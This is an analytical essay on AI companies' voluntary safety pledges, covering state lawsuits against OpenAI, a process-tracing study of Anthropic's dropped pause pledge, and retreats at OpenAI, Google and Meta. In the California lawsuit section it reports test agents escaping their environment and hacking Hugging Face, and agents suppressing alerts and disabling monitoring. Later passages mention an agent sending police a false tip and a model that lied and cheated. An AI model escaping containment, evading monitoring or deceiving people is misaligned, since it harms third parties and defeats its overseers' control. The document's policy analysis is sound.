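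This calculation assumes that a company loses all the benefits of a pledge once people catch it breaking that pledge. The companies that missed their emissions targets mostly kept those benefits. Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 Pro is a milder example. The lawmakers' letter had no legal force, and the model was already on sale. Google did add the line about outside testers within two weeks of publishing a model card that left them out, so the criticism may have had some effect.

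Consumers do seem to mind broken promises when they notice them. In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Wagner, Lutz and Weitz ran three experiments in which participants learned about a company whose conduct contradicted its stated standards of social responsibility. Participants judged the company more hypocritical if it had stated its standards before breaking them than if it had stated them afterwards. Perceived hypocrisy worsened their view of the company's social responsibility and of the company as a whole. The damage was large enough that a company could end up worse off than if it had never stated its principles.

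AI safety pledges follow the more damaging order, because companies announce them before any model has tested them. But in the experiments, people blamed companies less if they had been prepared for bad news, a strategy called inoculation. Anthropic's warning in 2023 that its policy would almost certainly need "course correction" may have had this effect, whatever the company's reason for including it.

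The effects are probably weaker in the market, for two reasons. First, the experiments measured attitudes, and a customer who thinks less of a company may still buy its model if it is the best available. Second, participants were shown both the promise and the conduct, whereas few customers of an AI company will read its safety framework, let alone notice that it has skipped a test.

Employees are better placed to notice a broken commitment. They are also hard to replace, so a company that relies on a few hundred specialists has reason to fear their disapproval. How much this protects the public depends on whether employees can speak out. By June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies in the index, had published a whistleblowing policy. The panel criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company, and it cited complaints of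 retaliation at Google DeepMind. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, October 2026) noted a controversy over researchers whom OpenAI had fired. Employees who expect to lose their jobs for raising a concern are less likely to raise it, so a lack of reported breaches is poor evidence that there were none.

### When a safety statement becomes deception

A promise that no law required can still have legal consequences. American states have consumer-protection laws against deceptive business practices. The details vary, but a state generally has to show that a company's claims were likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. It doesn't have to show that a law required the company to be safe, because the offence is making the deceptive claim.

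Suppose a developer advertises that its filters block 99 per cent of attack requests but has secretly stopped testing them. No statute requires that rate, but a state could argue that customers chose the product partly because of a claim the developer had no basis for making. The developer would be safer if it had written that it "takes security seriously", which is too vague to prove false, or that it "aims" to block 99 per cent. It could also defend itself by showing that the claim was true when it was made and that it openly withdrew the claim once the facts changed.

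Deception law therefore applies most strongly when a company breaks a promise it hasn't withdrawn, and much less when it withdraws the promise openly. Like the fines under SB 53, it also gives companies a reason to prefer modest or vague promises.

Florida brought the first state lawsuit of this kind against OpenAI in June 2026. The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). EPIC, an American privacy group, reports that Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe, and argues that no law has an exemption for AI.

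More states followed in October. On 14 October, Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) reported suits from eight attorneys general. They accuse OpenAI of breaking state consumer-protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults in a reckless pursuit of profit (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). Arizona alleges that the company deceived residents about how safe ChatGPT was (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*).

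Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October under the state's deceptive trade practices law. The state alleges that the company markets ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards fail to protect users, and that the product has encouraged suicides and helped mass shooters. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation and, unusually, wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

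OpenAI answered that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT's safeguards, and that AI policy should apply to the whole industry, not just one company. The states still have to prove their claims. Politics may have influenced the timing in Texas, where the attorney general was in a close race for the US Senate, but that doesn't affect whether the claims are true.

Texas also asked the court to require OpenAI to get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models. If the court agreed, the expert could block a release, a power that no developer's safety framework gives to an outsider. OpenAI had promised only to police itself, and it would lose the freedom to revise that promise.

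These October cases all concern a consumer product and what OpenAI told its users about it. They don't depend on whether the company followed its safety framework, so even a complete victory for the states wouldn't settle whether breaking a framework counts as deception. Judges could reasonably doubt that ordinary customers rely on a technical policy they have never read.

### California and the Hugging Face break-in

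California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 is about how OpenAI tested unreleased models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A group of state attorneys general then wrote to OpenAI that its actions may have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

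OpenAI doesn't dispute that its AI broke into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research systems. Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

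The state's account of OpenAI's knowledge and honesty remains an allegation. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state claims that:

- OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.
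- It had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July and to its stronger safeguards.

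California relies on two laws. The charge that OpenAI misled the public falls under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, so the state can use it against dangerous testing even if OpenAI never said anything untrue. The claim about oversight, unlike the nuisance claim, is about a broken promise. It comes closer than the October suits to testing whether a company can be liable for misdescribing its own safety practices.

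The size of any penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If the court counted only the 53 or so undisclosed incidents, the total would be about $265,000. If it counted one violation for each of 100,000 misled customers, the total would be $500 million. Texas values OpenAI at more than $1.4 trillion, so the smaller sum would not be a deterrent. Court orders on how OpenAI tests its models, or the surrender of profits that California is also seeking, could cost the company far more than the fines.

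Lawsuits like this could also lead companies to disclose less. California's complaint uses OpenAI's own reports, including its disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The few firms that suffered for missing their emissions targets had likewise admitted the failure themselves. But incomplete disclosure can also hurt a company. OpenAI allegedly disclosed only 27 of 80 incidents, and it would not have faced that allegation if it had disclosed them all.

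Mandatory disclosure would remove most of this choice. In October 2026 the White House ordered leading AI companies to disclose any "rogue AI" incidents they knew of. The order came after Anthropic took months to tell the authorities that one of its agents had filled in visa applications and sent the police a false tip. Kahn calls the order the closest the Trump administration had come to mandating anything from the AI labs.

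Some people want to go further and make developers strictly liable, as tiger owners are in many places, so that they would pay for harm their systems caused however careful they had been. The victim of an accident wouldn't need to show that the company had broken a pledge, or had ever made one. But a company could still drop a safeguard without penalty as long as nothing went wrong, and a catastrophe might cost more than any company could pay. Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work and could limit the open release of AI models.

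## A traced case: Anthropic's pledge to pause

There are only about a dozen AI developers to compare, so it helps to study one reversal closely through process tracing. The researcher lists rival explanations of an event, works out what evidence to expect if each were true, and looks for that evidence in dated records such as drafts, emails and board minutes.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence into four tests, which David Collier explained in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011). The examples in the table consider whether a hypothetical developer dropped its pledge because a rival launched a better model.

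| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | Managers complained about competition that year |
| Hoop | Still possible | Ruled out | The developer knew of the launch before it decided |
| Smoking gun | Almost certain | Slightly less likely | A board paper gives the launch as the reason |
| Doubly decisive | Almost certain, and its rivals are ruled out | Ruled out | Complete records of the decision show whether the launch settled it |

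A likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is:

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the explanation is true / chance of the evidence if it is false.

Suppose a researcher starts with a 50 per cent probability that the launch was the cause. If it was, there is a 30 per cent chance that a board paper names it. If it wasn't, the chance is 2 per cent, since somebody might have written such a paper as an excuse. Finding the paper gives a ratio of 0.30 / 0.02 = 15, which raises the probability to 94 per cent. Finding no paper gives a ratio of 0.70 / 0.98, or 0.71, which lowers it only to 42 per cent. Evidence that is equally likely under every explanation has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged.

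Anthropic's pause pledge suits this method because the company dated each version of its policy, and several people who worked on the rewrite discussed it in public. Its internal records remain private, so nobody outside the company can run a doubly decisive test.

### From a firm rule to a conditional one

Anthropic told the British government that its 2023 pledge to pause was perhaps the most notable part of its policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

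The policy had one exception, for an "extreme emergency". If, for example, a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it, Anthropic might loosen its rules after consulting governments. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and the company wrote in a footnote that other language models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

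Version 2.0, in October 2024, reversed that principle in another footnote. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that its models would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

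The changelog for version 2.0 doesn't mention this competitor clause. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A critic in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected to a different change, under which employees would design the tests as they went along and send the results to a chief executive who had strong incentives to release the model.

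The next dispute was about Anthropic's 2023 promise to define level 4, including tests for early signs of level 4 abilities, before it trained a level 3 model. The company dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, explaining in its changelog that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

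On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards as a precaution, and critics accused it of breaking the 2023 promise. The company replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that the current one defined thresholds for safeguards stricter than level 3. This was accurate, but the current policy didn't include the detailed warning-sign tests that Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic didn't formally breach its policy, because it had changed the rule first, but it did so less than eight weeks before releasing the model that would have triggered the promise.

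Version 3.0 followed on 24 February 2026. The rule on pausing had by then gone through three forms:

| Version | When Anthropic must stop | What rivals' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards lag behind its models' abilities | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | When level 3 security isn't ready for a model that needs it | Anthropic may lower the safeguards it requires |
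| 3.0, February 2026 | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close rivals have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them | Whether the promise applies at all |

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 removed the general promise to hold back a model if Anthropic couldn't keep its risks acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that it is now unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes unilaterally. The new version also no longer specifies required safeguards two levels ahead, and it drops radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without explaining why.

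Anthropic kept its existing level 3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. The board still has to approve changes to the policy.

Anthropic also still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. It currently defines this as a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every competitor that has such a model, or is close to one, can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good.

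Suppose Anthropic is about to build such a model and has two close rivals, only one of which has strong safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and one rival lacks strong safeguards. The 2023 pledge would have required a pause here if Anthropic's own safeguards weren't ready. The two promises also don't cover a model that is dangerous in some other way, such as by being very good at biology, but falls short of that threshold for speeding up research. Version 3.4, published in July, still had an appendix on competitors, so the conditional promises have lasted at least in outline.

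The main additions were the Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. These reports cover the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks, and Anthropic must explain in them whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If it judges the industry-wide risk from AI to be high but goes ahead partly because its rivals pose similar risks, it must describe what it knows about those rivals and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison with rivals is a major factor in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

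The Trust's approval is a real check, since the company otherwise only has to consult the Trust about changes to the policy. The requirement for outside review is weaker because it applies only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was about collective action. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Kaplan added that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

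This argument depends on a forecast. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it described had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The competitor clause in version 2.0 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if that situation arose, so collective action alone doesn't explain why the company had to rewrite the rule in advance.

The other reasons help to fill that gap. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had helped to develop the general idea of such policies in 2023, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy gave the company a bad incentive. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to pause or accept huge costs, so its staff were under pressure to argue that the model fell short. They could more easily write an honest report without that penalty.

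The evidence about thresholds was also harder to interpret than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous results were unlikely to do that.

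The last reason was that the company thought it couldn't meet the security standards that more capable models would require. The announcement cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that the highest standard, meant to stop the best-equipped state attackers, was "currently not possible". Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He thought the company could be ready in time only if it paused, possibly for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

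This is the weakest of the three reasons for calling the pledge a mistake. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that complying with higher safety levels might require "research or technical breakthroughs", and it promised to pause if they came too late. When Anthropic found that safeguards would not be ready, it was therefore in the very situation the pledge was meant for. The bad incentive was a real flaw, but Anthropic could have dealt with it in other ways, such as by letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

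### Was it a broken promise?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the fullest case against Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026). Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting that it would not keep its promises rather than quietly breaking them later, but argued that people had relied on those promises and that breaking them made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another.

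The evidence that people relied on the pledge is mostly testimony. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, said that its employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. One employee, Evan Hubinger, had publicly rebuked someone for claiming that it was unclear when the company would pause, and quoted the pledge in reply. Hubinger later said that he had described where the lines were and hadn't promised that they would never move. The account of another employee, Drake Thomas, is stronger evidence than Habryka's recollection because Thomas thinks version 3.0 is an improvement. He conceded that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgement.

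Karnofsky defended himself partly by saying that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Version 2.0 did include that warning. The 2023 policy reserved a general right to make changes, but its only exception based on another developer's conduct was for an extreme emergency, and its footnote ruled out the looser standard.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they thought the competitor clause already made the pledge conditional. As they saw it, Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and invoke the clause when the time came, or drop the pledge openly and offer more transparency. Relying on the clause would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They preferred that Anthropic drop the pledge openly,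 although they worried that other companies would copy the retreat but not the Risk Reports.

Their comparison is persuasive for the options it covers, but Anthropic had others. Williams and Freund themselves suggest two that wouldn't have depended on what rivals did: committing to minimum staffing for its safety goals, and requiring board approval to release models above a certain level of ability.

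The 2023 rule was meant to stop Anthropic from building models it couldn't make safe, whatever anyone else was doing. Version 3.0 gave up that protection, so it was a retreat rather than a correction. Anthropic's defence is that the right aim was always to reduce the total risk from AI. If so, the company is defending a change in the rule's purpose as well as its terms, rather than arguing that the new terms serve the original purpose better.

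### Competition, learning, politics or drift

**Competition** passes its main hoop test. The theory predicts that companies will drop promises to stop before promises to test or report, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge while expanding its reporting. The promises Anthropic kept are even better evidence. A company that feared being the only one to hold back would promise to delay only when it was safely ahead or when its rivals were also being careful, and Anthropic kept its promise to delay in those two cases. None of the other explanations predicts that pattern so precisely.

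A week before the change, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei had admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits. This is weak, straw-in-the-wind evidence, because the head of almost any AI company could say the same at almost any time.

The timing fits less well with the idea that a particular rival's advance prompted the change, because Karnofsky had been pushing for something like version 3.0 since February 2025. Anthropic also wasn't obviously losing, and Mowshowitz thought it was arguably in the lead by April 2026. The remaining explanation is that Anthropic's leaders expected the pledge to require a pause soon, thought the pause would be too damaging, and withdrew the pledge before it could bind them, much as the theory of revisable promises predicts.

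**Learning** also explains a good deal. A company learning from experience should keep what worked, and to some extent Anthropic did. It credited the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and it kept those filters. The Risk Reports grew out of a safeguards report that staff had found useful in 2025. Karnofsky also described problems in more detail than a cover story would need. But learning doesn't explain why Anthropic made its remaining promises to delay depend on competitors.

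Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has an interest in how people judge the change. That is a reason to give less weight to his opinion that the new policy is safer. The dates he gives are more reliable, because colleagues could easily contradict them.

**Political change** was probably a background cause. Anthropic listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons. In the standard theory, firms make pledges to prevent laws, but Karnofsky hoped that pledges like Anthropic's would help governments write them. Some laws followed, including California's, but they required companies to publish safety frameworks and didn't require them to pause under specified conditions. The pledge therefore lost much of its political value when strict rules became less likely. But Karnofsky says the company had known this for some time, so it doesn't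 explain why the change came in February 2026.

**Drift** describes the earlier changes better than the last one. In 2023 Anthropic rejected rivals' behaviour as an excuse. A year later it accepted that excuse in a footnote, and in 2026 it organised the whole policy around it. Version 3.0 therefore looks like a smaller change when compared with the version it replaced than with the 2023 policy. The footnote also served as a precedent. Karnofsky cited it, as did Williams and Freund, to show that the pledge had always been, or had already become, conditional. But drift in the strict sense means that nobody decides on the overall change, and here a senior employee argued for it for a year, the board approved it and the company announced it.

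These explanations are compatible. Experience gave Anthropic reasons to rewrite its policy, and weak prospects for regulation made the pledge less useful. Competition best explains why the company dropped its promise to stop except where rivals posed no threat.

### What the Pentagon dispute can explain

Anthropic published version 3.0 during a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The company insisted on keeping its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February, the day version 3.0 came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of that week to accept the department's terms. Enterprise AI World linked the two events in its headline, which said Anthropic was rolling back its pledge "amid threats" from the department.

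Anthropic kept both limits, and the department then designated it a supply chain risk. In March, the company won a preliminary injunction, which protects it while its case continues but doesn't settle whether the government acted lawfully.

The idea that the February ultimatum created version 3.0 fails a hoop test, because the proposal would have had to come after the threats. Karnofsky dates his own efforts to a year before them. In a discussion quoted by Mowshowitz, Thomas said that early discussion of a similar policy was widely available to staff in January 2025, and that near-final drafts had circulated for at least three months.

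The explanation that Anthropic gave in to a threat also fails a second test. A company that gives in should give up what the other side is asking for. The department objected to limits on how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic refused to remove them. Version 3.0 instead changed the company's rules on when it would train and release its models.

The dispute could still have hastened or delayed the final decision, because Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently". It could also have made the company's leaders more pessimistic about federal safety rules, and so more willing to approve a draft they already had. Minutes of the board's last few meetings could test both possibilities. Without them, the coincidence in timing is only weak evidence that the dispute affected the decision.

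### A delay without a pledge

Nine months later Anthropic did pause, at least for a while. Amodei revealed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models.

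*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models required a higher standard of security and alignment (making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend) than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

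Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described the essay as a sequel to one from September in which Amodei had called for a slowdown. The new essay also proposed principles for legislation. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them, they would:

- require companies to assess the risks of their models;
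- require testing and audits;
- place outside evaluators inside companies, with access like that of employees;
- limit the speed of AI development, to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human control;
- pace development at the frontier.

Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that Anthropic's own reasoning implied it should push harder for regulation. If no company can safely slow down alone, a law that binds them all is the obvious remedy, and Amodei was now asking for one.

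Early reactions were mixed. One reader replied to StanislavKrym that the announcement was more than a delay, because Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work. Mowshowitz was frustrated that Amodei again opened with AI's great potential and asserted, with little argument, that things would go well if everyone did their jobs.

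The delay counts against the broadest version of the February argument. Kaplan had said that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training, yet the company put off training its next model. In the passage explaining the delay, Amodei did not make it conditional on any rival doing the same. Anthropic evidently thought that it could manage a short delay and that the delay was worthwhile.

Karnofsky's narrower argument is easier to defend. In February he accepted that a unilateral pause might be a good idea in some circumstances, and objected only to promising one in advance, because nobody could specify those circumstances well enough. On this view, the new approach worked as he intended in November, when the company saw a need for stronger safeguards and acted on it without a rule forcing it to.

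The two kinds of restraint still differ. Under the 2023 pledge, outsiders knew in principle what would trigger a pause and what had to happen before it ended, even if the tests proved hard to interpret. In November, Anthropic chose the trigger, the standard and the length itself and announced them afterwards, so rivals couldn't have planned around the delay and a government couldn't have relied on it. A company can also accept a six-week delay but refuse a year-long one, which is roughly the case Karnofsky had in mind when he rejected the old security requirements.

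Circumstances had also changed by November. Anthropic had signed the White House accord alongside its main rivals, and 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. If laws seemed more likely than in February, a company that wanted them had more reason to show legislators, through its own restraint, that slowing down was possible. This fits the political explanation, which predicts that firms act more carefully when regulation looks likely again. But it also predicts that they will restore their pledges, and Anthropic had not restored its promise to pause.

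In April, Mowshowitz had predicted that Anthropic would almost always use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is a weak test of that prediction. January will provide a better one if the safeguards aren't ready by the planned date. Outsiders can judge the result only if Anthropic publishes the standard it set and the evidence that it has met that standard.

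## Reversals and kept promises at other AI companies

When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it faced strong rivals, weak prospects for regulation and ambiguous test results, so its case alone can't show which of these mattered. Other companies dropped promises when some of these suspected causes were missing, so comparing the cases can weaken some explanations.

The comparison also has to include promises that companies kept. Suppose a researcher finds ten broken promises, and a rival had launched a major model in the three months before nine of them were broken. If nine of ten kept promises had also faced a recent launch, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the launches would be no evidence that competition led companies to break their promises. If only three of the ten kept promises had faced one, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, which would be some evidence for competition.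 The first case is realistic, because launches are frequent. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI alone launched three models in September 2026.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mostly from specialised chips.

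*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never got close to a fifth. The team's chips came out of the company's ordinary budget. Managers reassessed that budget every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for more chips between reviews. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. The sources were anonymous, but Leike publicly confirmed that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

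The wording of OpenAI's promise makes it hard to say when the company broke it. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, over four years. One source said the alignment team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last schedule, a team that had received only 1% after ten months would have been on track. The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI could argue that its other alignment research counts. But it refused the team's requests and then disbanded it, so the fairest description is that OpenAI didn't carry out the promise.

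Competition can explain this. By March 2024 Google and Anthropic had models comparable to OpenAI's best, and chips reserved for long-term research couldn't be used to build or run products. Drift explains it about as well. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever lost his influence, and no one else on the team had enough to get it chips. OpenAI could then give the team too few in each quarterly budget without anyone repealing the promise. But another source said the shortage dated from the team's beginning, in which case Sutskever's loss of influence can't have caused it. The quarterly budgets from July to November 2023 would show whether the team was already short of chips.

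### Three retreats from bans on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. That day the company published a rewritten policy that it described as clearer and that omitted those words. Journalists noticed the deletion two days later. OpenAI then said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. The new policy still prohibited using its models to develop weapons or harm people.

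The change was partly a correction, because the ban on all military uses also ruled out harmless ones. But the old rule was easy to check. Under the new one, someone has to decide, for example, whether a model that sorts intelligence reports for an army is helping to harm people.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI wanted government customers, and the ban stood in the way. A rival's advance does not explain the timing well, because OpenAI was widely seen as the leading developer. Nor does a weaker threat of regulation, because President Biden had signed a broad executive order on AI less than three months earlier.

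Meta made a similar change in November 2024. The terms for its downloadable Llama models prohibited military use, and Meta made an exception for American agencies and contractors working on national security. It said this would help the United States lead in AI. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military purposes, which showed that Meta could do little to enforce the ban once people had downloaded the model. Meta named several defence contractors as partners, and such arrangements usually take more than a few days to make, so the report is more likely to have influenced the announcement than to have caused the policy.

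Google's pledge was older and more specific. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. On 4 February 2025 it deleted the list. In the new principles, Google instead promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

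Two senior Google executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. This is a reason for Google to work with democratic governments, but it doesn't explain why the company had to drop its limit on surveillance. Google's retreat was clearer than OpenAI's because Google also gave up its ban on weapons.

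Google had made the pledge mainly to satisfy its employees, but by 2025 it seems to have feared their disapproval less than in 2018. In 2024 it fired dozens of employees who had protested against its cloud contract with Israel. Its rivals had meanwhile entered the defence market, which added to the pressure to drop the pledge. Anthropic had begun to supply American defence agencies through Palantir, and OpenAI had formed a partnership with Anduril, which makes weapons. A weaker threat of law does not seem to explain the change. President Trump had revoked Biden's order two weeks earlier, but that order had not stopped companies from selling AI for weapons.

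Demand from governments gave companies a strong incentive to loosen such promises, but a company didn't have to drop every restriction to win this business. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, while Anthropic still limited military uses of Claude. Anthropic also kept both limits at issue in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

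### OpenAI's competitor clause

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping novices make known biological weapons. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

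The competitor clause covers both levels. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in the same area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must meet three further conditions:

- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
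- It keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, which applied even if a rival was only about to cross a threshold. But using that clause would also have required Anthropic to press the US government for regulation, a requirement OpenAI's conditions don't include.

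Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99 per cent of attack requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters block 60 per cent. Under the clause, OpenAI could lower its standard to 61 per cent if it judged that this made little difference to the overall risk. The least careful company with a comparable model would then set the minimum standard. The clause also contains no promise to restore the safeguards if the rival improves, though a firm hoping for mutual restraint would have reason to include one.

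OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can decide without them, and the board can reverse leadership's decision. The group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are good enough. The framework doesn't require a public acknowledgement in that case.

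OpenAI justified the clause by arguing that its safeguards would achieve less if a rival were careless. This is true if attackers can switch to the rival's model, but less convincing if OpenAI's model is much easier to obtain or better at the task. OpenAI gave broader reasons for the revision as a whole, including faster releases, a growing number of developers and lessons from experience. Its list of changes describes the clause only as clarifying its focus on marginal risk, the risk its models add to what already exists.

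Competition best explains OpenAI's clause about its rivals. Three months before the revision, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a free model that rivalled OpenAI's reasoning models, and the theory predicts that firms afraid of holding back alone will make their promises conditional. The weaker threat of federal regulation under Trump may have contributed, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI made its safeguards conditional on its rivals' behaviour instead of deleting them. Learning explains other parts of the revision better than it explains the clause, because OpenAI had not yet seen a rival release the kind of model the clause describes.

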